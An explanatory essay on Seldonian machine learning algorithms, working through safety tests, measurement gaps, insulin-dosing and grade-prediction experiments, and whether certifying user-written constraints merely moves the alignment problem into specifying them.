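# Whether certifying user-specified constraints moves the alignment problem into writing the constraint

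## High-confidence constraints and the objection to them

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that guarantees, with a probability its user chooses, that whatever it returns stays within limits the user has set on its behavior. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed the idea in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and gave the full account in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), published in *Science*. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who deals in probabilities, unlike Asimov's robots, which have absolute laws. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, offers software that lets engineers build such algorithms into their own systems, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method to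 language models.

High-confidence constraints are appealing because someone who wants to use machine learning in lending or medicine can ask for a guarantee about a particular harm and get either the guarantee or a refusal. The objection is that the guarantee covers only the harm as the user described it, and describing the harm may be the hard part.

### Maximizing an objective, with or without a penalty

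Most machine learning works by maximizing something. An algorithm takes in data and returns a solution, which might be a line through some points, the weights of a neural network or a rule for setting doses. Whoever sets up the problem picks a set Θ of possible solutions and an objective f that scores each one, and the algorithm searches for

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

When the task is to predict a number, f is usually the negative mean squared error, so smaller errors score higher. The algorithm has no access to the true f and can only estimate it from the data.

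That formula has no term for harm, and using it can cause harm that nobody intended. Thomas and colleagues show this with invented data on job applicants. Each applicant has a true aptitude and a résumé score, which equals the aptitude plus random noise. Applicants in group A have an average aptitude of 1 and those in group B an average of −1, on a scale from about −3 to 3. The task is to fit a line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score alone. Because the scores are noisy, the most accurate line predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the score. The average member of A, whose score is 1, therefore gets a prediction of 0.67, which is a third of a point too low. The average member of B gets −0.67, which is a third of a point too high. The gap of 0.67 between the two groups' mean errors is unfair, but it results from making the line as accurate as possible, so even an infinite amount of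 data would not remove it.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty. Instead of accuracy alone, the algorithm maximizes

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|,

where MSE is the mean squared error, d is the gap in mean errors between the groups, and λ sets how much each unit of gap costs. Engineers call this a soft constraint.

A user may know that a gap above 0.1 is unacceptable without knowing which λ will keep the gap within that limit, because λ sets how much squared error to accept in return for a reduction in unfairness. In the applicant example, the right value is about 4.9. Thomas and colleagues could read that off a graph only because they had invented the population and could draw a thousand fresh data sets from it, which no real employer can do. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch for a related method. Users want to keep risk below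 some level, but the available algorithms require a setting, such as a penalty weight, and users have to find out by trial and error which setting produces which outcome.

A λ that works on average can still fail on a particular data set, since a small sample may show no gap between groups whose true gap is large. The search can also stop short of the best solution. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a robot whose training includes a penalty for hurting people. Most algorithms of the kind that would train it aren't guaranteed to find the optimum from finite data, so the resulting network may be a suboptimal one that hurts people anyway. Even a perfect search could produce a policy that violates the constraint, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through their architecture, gives a counterexample in which no finite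 penalty can ensure that every reward-maximizing policy obeys a hard constraint. The result is narrow, since it shows only that such settings exist, typically where violations are rare and highly rewarded, but a guarantee has to hold in those settings too.

The user could instead remove the harmful solutions from Θ before the search begins, but only if they knew which ones were harmful. For the robot, this means knowing which of the countless settings of a neural network lead to an injury, which nobody knows.

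### A constraint on the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues place the requirement on the algorithm rather than on the solution. The user supplies two things. The first is a behavioral constraint g, a function that scores how undesirable a solution's behavior is, built so that a score of zero or less is acceptable. The second is a tolerance δ, the largest probability the user accepts that the algorithm returns a solution violating the constraint. If D stands for the data, a for the algorithm and a(D) for the solution that comes out, the algorithm must satisfy

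Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

An employer who tolerates a gap of up to 0.1 between the groups would write g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1. A user may supply several pairs (g, δ), and each constraint holds separately with its own probability.

The only random thing in the formula is the data the user happened to collect. Any given solution either violates the constraint or does not. If the user could gather a great many complete data sets from the same source and run the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ percent of the runs would return a violating solution. So δ is not the share of individual decisions that go wrong, which belongs in g. A hospital that wants its classifier to miss fewer than one malignant tumor in a thousand writes that rate into g and uses δ to set how sure it wants to be that the classifier meets it. Setting δ to zero is no use in practice. The UMass Amherst research group's website,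 *AI Safety*, explains that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

The algorithm's designer first defines the goal as finding, among all algorithms under consideration, the one that scores best on the objective while meeting every constraint of the form above. The designer then decides which kinds of g the algorithm will accept and how a user will enter them, and finally builds the algorithm. Finding the best one is generally intractable, so the framework requires only that the constraints hold and that the algorithm make some attempt at the objective. An algorithm that meets this standard is Seldonian.

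### A worked example: the junk-mail filter

For example, an office manager wants a junk-mail filter. The objective is to catch as much junk as possible. The harm is genuine mail landing in the junk folder. She will accept this for at most 2 percent of genuine messages, so g(θ) is the share of them that filter θ misfiles, minus 0.02. She sets δ at 0.05. Her archive holds 10,000 genuine messages and plenty of junk.

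The algorithm first splits the data. One of the regression algorithms in the *Science* paper uses 20 percent to choose a solution and 80 percent to test it, which here means 2,000 genuine messages for choosing and 8,000 for testing.

Candidate selection uses the smaller part to choose a single filter. The form of the coming test and the number of messages in it are fixed in advance, so this step can predict which filters are likely to pass, erring on the pessimistic side. Among those, it picks the one that catches the most junk.

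The safety test then runs that one filter on the 8,000 held-out messages. Suppose it misfiles 40 of them, or 0.5 percent. The true rate could be higher, so the test adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average: √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where m is the number of messages. With m = 8,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.37 percentage points. The high-confidence upper bound on the misfiling rate is therefore 1.87 percent, just under the limit, so the algorithm returns the filter.

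If the filter had misfiled 80 messages, the bound would have been 2.37 percent and the filter would have failed, even though its observed error rate was half of what the manager allows. With an archive of only 1,000 genuine messages, 800 of them held out, the margin alone is 4.3 points, so even a filter that misfiled none of them would fail. In both cases the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), and the manager keeps her old filter or collects more mail.

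The split matters because candidate selection picks a filter for doing well on certain messages, and that filter will tend to look better on those messages than on new ones. The proof of the guarantee depends on testing the filter on data that was not used to choose it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds however the data are distributed. The more familiar Student's t-test needs far fewer messages. With 4 misfiled out of 800, it gives an upper bound of about 0.9 percent, and the filter passes. But the t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when only four messages were misfiled. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian, and they focus on them because strictly Seldonian algorithms can require an impractical amount of data.

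An algorithm that always returned NSF ("No Solution Found") would satisfy any constraint but be useless, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that an algorithm is useful. It also matters how often the algorithm returns a solution. NSF is the right answer when a user demands the impossible, such as two definitions of fairness that cannot both hold. Returning NSF also presupposes a fallback, such as the manager's old filter or a doctor's current treatment. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when a decision has to be made and there is no existing way of making it.

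### Who carries which burden

In this framework, the user is whoever applies the algorithm to a problem. Thomas and colleagues include a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, and machine learning researchers. The designer is typically a machine learning researcher, who must build the algorithm without knowing what future users will want to forbid. Thomas and colleagues' central claim is that the framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behavior from the user to the designer. Thomas told a reporter for the Los Angeles Times' *Even computer algorithms can be biased* (2019) that users are "the experts in their field but perhaps not in machine learning". The group writes on its UMass Amherst website that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how designers could have given the user the means to prevent it, instead of what the user did wrong.

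Certifying constraints does relieve the manager of a good deal of work. She doesn't have to find a λ, know how her future mail will be distributed, or work out which filter settings cause misfiling. She doesn't even need to know the true value of g for any filter. In the version that Thomas and colleagues built for insulin dosing, the user only has to recognize a bad outcome in a record of what happened.

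The user still decides what counts as harm, how much harm is acceptable, and what level of confidence is required. Making an algorithm "well-behaved" means defining good behavior and then making the algorithm comply, and the framework transfers only the second task to the designer. If g poorly describes what the manager objects to, the designer cannot tell.

Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive-care physician and MIT researcher, was an early critic of the handover itself. He told the Los Angeles Times that machine learning experts should stay involved throughout so they can spot and fix an algorithm's bad behavior, and that doctors and nurses should play a larger part in developing the tools they rely on. His objection is strongest when an algorithm causes a harm the constraint did not mention, because a person watching might catch it and the safety test cannot.

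### The disclaimer and the objection

Both versions of the paper say on their opening pages that the framework does not address the problem of giving machines a sense of morality or human-like values, nor that of "avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". It addresses a narrower failure, in which a system misbehaves because its users had no effective way to specify and constrain the behavior they were worried about. According to the Stanford News announcement of the paper, the premise of the work is that if people can define unsafe or unfair outcomes mathematically, it should be possible to build algorithms that learn to avoid them with high confidence.

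The objection is to the "if". Stating it requires a definition of alignment, and there are many competing ones. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system behaves as intended, which is the working definition in much current research. The argument has three premises.

1. The guarantee concerns only g.
2. Someone must write g.
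3. For the harms that matter most, writing a g that captures the harm is as hard as alignment itself.

If all three hold, certifying that g ≤ 0 moves the alignment problem for those harms into writing g and leaves it about as large as before.

Premise 1 follows from the formula because g is the only term in it that describes bad behavior. The junk-mail filter that passed its test had misfiled 40 genuine messages. It would have passed even if all 40 had come from the office's one large client, because the manager's g counts messages regardless of who sent them.

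Premise 2 is nearly as secure. A user can avoid writing an equation by labeling examples or by training a model on other people's judgments, but g then inherits any mistakes in those labels or judgments. Researchers working on other kinds of guarantee have met the same problem. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) presents a framework that checks the output of a code-writing agent against fixed tests called guards, and lists among its limitations that "the agent is only as reliable as the guard function itself". A guard can check whether a program runs correctly, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the program's interface is pleasant to use.

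The remaining premise, premise 3, is the one the argument mostly depends on and the one worth disputing, though it has respectable support. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes specification, which covers stating what a system should do and validating that this is desirable, from verification, which checks that the system meets the specification. A safety test belongs to verification, but the institute sees "fundamental limitations" in specification. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that high-level human goals are difficult to express in mathematics, so in most applications the objective a developer writes down is only a proxy for the real aim. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under stated conditions, if a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes, the designer would have to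 supply a prohibitively large amount of information to make that objective safe.

Those last two works, however, are about objectives, and g is a constraint. An objective has to rank every outcome the system might bring about, because the system will search for the one that ranks highest, whereas a constraint only has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The manager's constraint, "No more misfiled mail than we have now," is far easier to state than a full account of how an office should handle its correspondence. So the proof does not apply to constraints as it stands, and premise 3 needs a separate argument.

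A constraint restricts the algorithm only on the matters it mentions, and everywhere else the algorithm can optimize the objective freely. One constraint is enough if misfiled mail is the only thing that can go badly wrong, but if many things can, the user needs a constraint for each of them. A list long enough to be safe starts to look like the full specification that the constraint was supposed to spare her from writing. How far premise 3 holds therefore depends on whether the harm shows up in the data, whether the measure computed from that data still tracks the harm once an algorithm is optimizing against it, and whether anyone thought to include the harm in a constraint.

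## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Premise 1, that the guarantee concerns only g, comes from the formula. The formula's short proof separates two kinds of failure: either an assumption of the proof is false, or every assumption is true and the solution still does too much harm.

### The proof

Call the solution that candidate selection picks θc, and call the upper bound that the safety test computes for g(θc) U.

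1. To violate the constraint, the algorithm has to return a θc with g(θc) > 0. Returning NSF cannot violate it, because Thomas and colleagues define g(NSF) to be zero or less.
2. The algorithm returns θc only when U ≤ 0. In a violating run, therefore, U ≤ 0 < g(θc), and the upper bound lies below the true value.
3. For any one solution chosen without looking at the held-out data, a valid bound lies below the true value with probability at most δ.
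4. Candidate selection uses only the other part of the data, so θc is such a solution. A violating run therefore has probability at most δ.

The proof doesn't depend on how candidate selection works. The safety test would protect the user equally well whether the candidate came from a clever search or a random pick, although a random pick would usually end in NSF.

Since δ is a share of all runs, it doesn't limit the share of returned solutions that violate the constraint. Suppose every available junk-mail filter misfiles too much mail. With δ at 0.05, the algorithm returns NSF in at least 95 percent of runs, but every filter it returns is bad. So a manager who has just received a filter can't conclude that it has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

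The tolerances also add up. With ten constraints, each at δ = 0.05, at least one could fail in up to half of all runs. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm accounts for this in a small case: a limit on the absolute gap between two groups is two limits, one in each direction, so the algorithm tests each at δ/2.

### Where the assumptions enter

Step 3 requires the held-out cases to be independent draws from the distribution the solution will face in use. Thomas and colleagues define g as an average over the distribution that produced the data. If the office takes on a client whose mail is unlike anything in the archive, the certificate still holds for the old mail but may not hold for the new mail. Prinster and colleagues point to later Seldonian algorithms that allow for changes in the population's make-up or forecast how conditions will drift, though these require their own assumptions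 about the change.

The bound also has to be valid. Hoeffding's inequality requires values within a known range, which is easy to check when each message counts as 0 or 1. The t-test's bell-curve assumption is harder to check. Thomas and colleagues worry that a user may not know which false assumptions a quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on, and they ask designers to state those assumptions.

Step 4 requires the data split. If an algorithm searched all of Θ for a solution that looked safe on the same data, Thomas and colleagues calculate that the chance of an unsafe result could be as high as δ times the number of solutions in Θ. With δ at 0.05, that bound reaches 1 with only twenty filters, which makes the guarantee worthless. The same problem arises if a manager gets NSF, adjusts something and tries again on the same held-out messages.

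The test also needs an unbiased estimate of g, meaning one that is right on average. Thomas and colleagues ensure this by defining g as the long-run average of a statistic that the user supplies and the algorithm can compute from data, such as the share of messages misfiled. The estimate therefore can't be biased with respect to g, but g itself depends on how the data are gathered, including anything the procedure misses. The proof doesn't address whether g matches the harm the user had in mind.

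### The measurement gap

Let H(θ) be the actual harm that solution θ does, as a rate, and let M(θ) be the measured harm, the rate that the constraint computes from data. The measurement gap is the difference between them, so

H(θ) = M(θ) + gap(θ).

If the user's limit is τ, the constraint is g(θ) = M(θ) − τ. When the constraint holds, M(θ) ≤ τ, and all that follows for actual harm is

H(θ) ≤ τ + gap(θ).

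No step of the proof bounds the last term, and none could. Two hospitals could have identical records even if one recorded every injury and the other recorded only half. A Seldonian algorithm would return the same solution with the same certificate to both. The proof would be correct for both, but the second hospital would have twice as many injuries as its records show. Telling the hospitals apart would require information from outside the data and g.

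Suppose a company wants at most 5 percent of its chatbot's answers to be harmful. People can't read every answer, so a second language model acts as a judge and flags the harmful ones. The judge flags 300 of 10,000 held-out answers, or 3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 adds 1.22 percentage points, so the upper bound is 4.22 percent and the chatbot passes.

Now suppose that the judge catches only half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, so 300 flags mean about 600 harmful answers. The actual rate is then about 6 percent, 3 points above the flagged rate, and the chatbot exceeds the company's limit. The certificate is still valid, because the answers were independent, the flagged share was an unbiased estimate of how often the judge flags, and the bound held.

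The company might hope to fix this by testing more answers. If the judge goes on flagging 3 percent, the results are these:

| Held-out answers | Flagged | Margin | Upper bound | Result | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.87 points | 6.87% | NSF | about 6% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1.22 points | 4.22% | passes | about 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.12 points | 3.12% | passes | about 6% |

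With a thousand answers the company gets NSF, which happens to be the right result. More data replaces that correct refusal with a certificate, and still more data makes the constraint appear to be met by a wider margin.

A judge can also flag harmless answers. If it flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, the gap is (1 − s)H − f(1 − H), or missed harmful answers minus false alarms, as shares of all answers. A judge that caught half of the harmful answers but also flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones would produce the same 3 percent of flags when the actual rate was about 2.1 percent. The certificate would then be stricter than the company asked for.

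### Which errors more data cures

More data reduces sampling error, the chance that the held-out cases happen to look better than the population they came from. The margin for this error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. But more data doesn't correct for a judge that misses half the harm, or for cases drawn from the wrong population.

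Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show how badly this can go. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official counts. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail with more care, came much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's April estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

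The survey's operators disputed parts of this in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They objected that the analysis leaves out errors other than unrepresentative sampling, and that no single number can sum up whether a survey suits every purpose. But they accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. The dispute over the cause matters little for a safety test, because the margin would not reflect either a skewed sample or wrong answers.

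A different kind of data helps. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the chatbot company's problem of certifying that a failure rate is below a limit when the judge makes mistakes. The method uses a small set of human-labeled answers to estimate s and f, then adjusts the pass mark to match. If the judge catches half of the harm and raises no false alarms, a limit of 5 percent harmful answers becomes a limit of 2.5 percent flagged answers. The method then lowers the mark further because s and f are only estimates.

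Suppose people read 1,000 answers and find 60 harmful, 30 of which the judge had flagged. Feng and colleagues' formula puts the pass mark at about 1.91 percent when the judge reviews 10,000 answers, so the chatbot, at 3 percent, fails. If the judge reviews a million, the mark rises only to 1.97 percent. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 answers that people found harmful. Finding 60 harmful answers in 1,000 would be a bad result even without a judge, and Feng and colleagues also work out how good a judge must be for adding it to work better than using the human labels alone.

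Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach a similar result for estimating a rate. They use a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests, which in the chatbot's terms is

H = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

With 3 percent flagged, s = 0.5 and f = 0, the formula gives 6 percent, as in the example. Lee and colleagues find that as the number of judged answers grows without limit, only the human-labeled set limits the precision of the estimate. A poor judge is hard to correct for because it makes the denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. If the judge caught one harmful answer in ten, a one-point error in the flagged rate would become a ten-point error in the estimated rate of harm.

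So a user can sometimes measure the gap and correct for it. But Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, as do Feng and colleagues, so the correction closes only the gap between the judge and the people who check it. If an answer causes harm weeks later, where no reader can see it, the labels will miss that harm too. The error rates also may not hold for a new chatbot, particularly one that an algorithm selected because it drew few flags.

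### Other certificates have the same form

Conformal risk control, a method for adjusting a trained model, has the same gap as Seldonian algorithms. The user chooses a loss, which measures how bad an outcome is, and a limit α. The method then sets a parameter, whose higher values are more cautious, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The proof treats the next case as equally likely to be any case in a set that includes it, so its expected loss is the set's average loss. Because the next case hasn't been seen, the method uses the maximum possible loss for it. The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the parameter increases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

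They tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the software missed. The limit on the average loss was 10 percent, and over 1,000 random splits of the images it came to 9.87 percent. This guarantee bounds the average loss, while the Seldonian guarantee is a high-probability bound. Prinster and colleagues explain that a bound on the average is usually tighter but permits occasional violations, whereas a high-probability bound is more conservative and protects better against the worst outcomes. Both guarantees, though, apply only to what is measured. Here the loss compares the software's marks with the marks in the data set, so if the person who labeled an image overlooked part of a polyp, the loss does not increase when the software misses that part too.

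A formal proof removes chance but still leaves a gap. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a computer-checked proof that its code behaves as specified. Another proof shows that secrets do not leak, assuming that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that this assumption is false and that the proof does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker can learn a secret from how long an operation takes. seL4's developers add that users may still have expectations that the proved properties do not capture.

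### Three readings of "moves the problem"

If every certificate leaves such a gap, the gap alone can't settle whether the argument against Seldonian algorithms succeeds. That depends on how the remaining problem compares with the one the user started with, and "moves the problem" could mean three different things.

In premise 3, the critic claims that the problem stays the same size. If so, users who constrain serious harms should find the remaining gaps about as large, and as hard to detect, as the failures they were trying to prevent.

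Certification may shrink the alignment problem rather than move it into writing the constraint. At first, the chatbot company didn't know how often the judge would flag future answers or how much harm the judge misses. The safety test settles the flag rate to within 1.22 points. The amount of missed harm is still uncertain, but a thousand human readings greatly reduce that uncertainty. Where users can check their measures with this little effort, certification has left them with less to do.

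Certification may isolate the alignment problem, whatever its size, in a place where people can inspect it. The seL4 developers defend their proofs this way, arguing that a list of assumptions lets people examine a few small, specific pieces, including about 340 lines of assembly code, instead of many thousands of lines of code. Similarly, a doctor who could learn nothing from a neural network's weights can read a constraint and object that it counts every low blood sugar reading equally. Isolating the problem can therefore help even if it is large, but only if someone reads the constraint, knows enough to object and has some way to check it. It helps least when the constraint omits a harm, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

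## Writing a constraint in practice: insulin doses and grade predictions

Readers can object to a constraint only after someone writes it down. Thomas and colleagues had to write several for their experiments on insulin doses and students' grades. Their supplement gives the formulas, the results and, for insulin, what happened when they changed the formula. They present both experiments as proofs of principle rather than systems ready for use, so the choices they made in setting up the experiments matter more than the results.

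### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high (hyperglycemia), which does its damage over the long term. Too large a dose drives it low (hypoglycemia), which can cause confusion, coma or death. A program called a bolus calculator recommends the dose. The one in the experiment uses the formula

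dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where 108 is the target in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). A doctor has to tune CF and CR to the patient. CF is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers, so a smaller CR means a larger dose.

The patient was "adult#003" in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The patient ate three meals a day, at random times and in random amounts. Thomas and colleagues assumed a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each day the calculator drew a pair of values at random from that range, which included good settings, with CR near 10, and dangerous ones, with CR near 8.5. The algorithm had to pick a better range from 27 smaller ones, each a quarter the size of the original.

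The objective scores every minute of the day by the squared distance from 108, and a given distance below the target costs twice as much as the same distance above it. The constraint uses only the lower half of this formula. A reading x below 108 adds a penalty of (108 − x)²/1623, and a higher reading adds nothing. If L(θ) is the average penalty under range θ, and θ₀ is the doctor's original range, then

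g(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀).

A new range is acceptable if it doesn't raise the average penalty. Thomas and colleagues set δ at 0.05.

With only 27 candidates, the algorithm doesn't need to split the data, so it tests them all on the same record and makes each test stricter to compensate. For each candidate, it averages the penalty over the days when the random settings fell inside that candidate's range, about a quarter of the record. It then uses a t-test to compare a pessimistic estimate for the candidate with an optimistic one for the original range. Each of these 28 estimates gets a tolerance of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, so that the total stays within 0.05. The algorithm returns the passing candidate with the best predicted objective.

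### What the constraint allowed

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with records of up to a year. The algorithm sometimes found a new range after one month of data and always found one after five. It never returned a range that raised the average penalty, whereas a similar algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar in its objective often did. An approximate model of the patient helped prevent these violations by making the estimates less noisy. Without the model there were more violations, though still well under 5 percent.

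Time with high blood sugar (180 mg/dL or more) often increased. The supplement calls this undesirable but notes that the constraint covered only low blood sugar. The increase was probably small, because the graph's whole axis spans less than three minutes a day, whether its values are percentages, as labeled, or fractions of a day. The objective gave high blood sugar half the weight of low blood sugar, so the algorithm allowed slightly more high blood sugar in return for less low blood sugar. No doctor was asked about that tradeoff, though many might accept it.

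The constraint also differs from the way people describe it. In their 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues called the constrained quantity the prevalence of hypoglycemia. In 2019 they called it the prevalence of low blood sugar, which is closer. Their threshold for hypoglycemia is 70 mg/dL, but the penalty starts at 108. A new range that added ten minutes a day at 50 mg/dL and removed two hours at 90 would therefore lower the average penalty and satisfy the constraint, even though it caused more hypoglycemia. The certificate did not rule this out, although it didn't happen in the experiment, where the patient began with about 15 minutes of hypoglycemia a day and the algorithm never increased it.

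### The same patient under other constraints

Thomas and colleagues then reran the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials for each.

The first counted every minute at or below 70 mg/dL equally. It held, but the algorithm needed more data before it returned anything. Thomas and colleagues think this is because the original penalty responds to a much wider range of readings, while a count of minutes below 70 stays at zero most of the time. The count also ignores how low a reading is, so a range that replaced twenty minutes at 69 with nineteen minutes at 40 would satisfy the constraint, although the patient would be in far more danger. The original penalty is weighted by severity and would detect that change.

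The second constraint counted minutes at or above 180, the harm that had increased in the original experiment. This time the algorithm returned No Solution Found (NSF) in every trial. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 candidate ranges and found that each one either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the objective. When they repeated the test on ten simulated adults, the algorithm seldom found a solution for eight of them. NSF was the right answer, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether to collect more data or give up on the request. The supplement lists as an open question how an algorithm could show why it returned NSF.

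The third constraint used the objective itself, so it allowed more low blood sugar if high blood sugar fell by enough. The algorithm changed the range only when it was confident that the overall score would improve.

The conflict between the two harms also depended on the patient's initial range. With a worse initial range (CR from 20 to 30, CF from 5 to 10), the original constraint on low blood sugar led to ranges that reduced both harms. A user who tested the constraint only on that patient could easily conclude that high blood sugar needed no constraint.

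The supplement leaves several questions to whoever would use such a system on real patients. Should the algorithm guarantee no increase in time spent hypoglycemic, or should severe episodes count for more? Should it allow a slight increase in mild hypoglycemia in exchange for a significant drop in hyperglycemia? If so, what numbers should define a slight increase, mild hypoglycemia and a significant drop?

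Suppose a doctor answers that one extra minute with blood sugar between 54 and 70 is worth accepting if it saves at least twelve minutes above 180. That is easy to write as a constraint, but the twelve is an exchange rate between two harms, and the penalty weight λ was awkward because it was an exchange rate too. Unlike λ, this one is in units the user understands, so a doctor can argue about it with a colleague without knowing anything about the algorithm.

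### Predicting grades

In the second experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the average grades of 43,303 university students in Brazil over their first three semesters, on a four-point scale. They tried linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On average, all three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two mean errors was 0.27 or 0.28 points. The UMass Amherst website rounds this to 0.3 and describes it as significant discrimination.

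The constraint limited this gap to 0.05 points, with δ set to 0.05. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a solution every time and reduced the gap to 0.03 or less, but their squared errors were slightly larger overall. Thomas and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as better predictions for everyone.

A gap in mean errors is only one way to describe unfairness. Positive and negative errors cancel, so if an algorithm predicted grades half a point too high for half of the women and half a point too low for the rest, the women's mean error would be zero. The supplement's general formula includes a function that can make some errors count more than others, but Thomas and colleagues use each error unchanged for simplicity. The constraint also treats the recorded grades as correct, which is a problem if the grading was unfair.

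### Typing in a definition of fairness

For a user who has a different idea of fairness, Thomas and colleagues built a classifier that accepts typed formulas. It predicts whether a student's average will reach 3.0. The user can combine standard quantities, such as the false negative rate among women, with numbers and arithmetic. A false negative here is a student who would reach 3.0 but whom the classifier predicts will fall short. The website gives two examples:

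|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

max(FN[male]/FN[female], FN[female]/FN[male]) < 1.1

Both constraints require similar false negative rates for men and women, but a classifier can satisfy one and violate the other. If it misses 2 percent of the successful men and 8 percent of the successful women, the difference is 0.06, which satisfies the first constraint, but the ratio is 4, which badly violates the second.

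To test a formula, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each quantity in it and then finds the worst value the formula could take. For example, suppose the intervals are 50 to 56 percent for the share of men with a favorable prediction and 44 to 50 percent for the share of women. The difference could be up to 12 points, so a limit of 15 points would hold, but a limit of 10 would lead to NSF.

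Software can make the typing even easier. The *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* describes a screen where users drag blocks together to build a formula, or click a button for one of five common definitions of fairness, the same five that Thomas and colleagues tested. But some harms are harder to write as formulas. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, and concede that a non-expert would struggle to express that harm mathematically. A user could instead label past outcomes as acceptable or not, as the University of Massachusetts' *Advanced Topics* tutorial suggests.

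### Why the definitions conflict

Giving users a button for each definition doesn't help them choose one, and the same classifier can pass under one definition and fail under another. Suppose 100 students apply from each of two schools, East and West, and 60 from East and 30 from West would reach a grade average of 3.0. A classifier predicts success for 50 students from East, 40 of them correctly, and for 25 from West, 20 of them correctly.

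This classifier's predictions of success are right 80 percent of the time at both schools, and it misses a third of the successful students at each. But it wrongly predicts success for 10 of the 40 unsuccessful students at East (25 percent) and only 5 of the 70 at West (7 percent).

The table applies the five definitions to these rates. The formulas follow the Seldonian Toolkit's *Predicting student GPAs from application materials with fairness guarantees*, and the limits come from the 2019 supplement.

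| Definition | What the user limits | Limit | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Smaller share of favorable predictions divided by the larger | At least 0.8 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | At most 0.15 | 0.25 | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.2 | 0 | Passes |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.2 | 0.18 | Passes |
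| Equalized odds | Sum of the last two differences | At most 0.35 | 0.18 | Passes |

A better classifier wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement, because some of it is arithmetic. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives an equation that holds for any classifier in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that actually has the predicted outcome, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For East, the equation gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.25. For West, the first factor is 0.43 and the other two are the same, so the rate is 0.07. If two groups have different values of p but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless every positive prediction is correct, in which case both rates are zero.

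Chouldechova studied a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data in which 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) is the other founding work on this conflict. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how large the gap in false positive rates can be. In two groups with outcome rates of 50 and 30 percent, positive predictions were right about equally often, 73 and 69 percent of the time, but the false positive rates were 26.7 and 9.3 percent.

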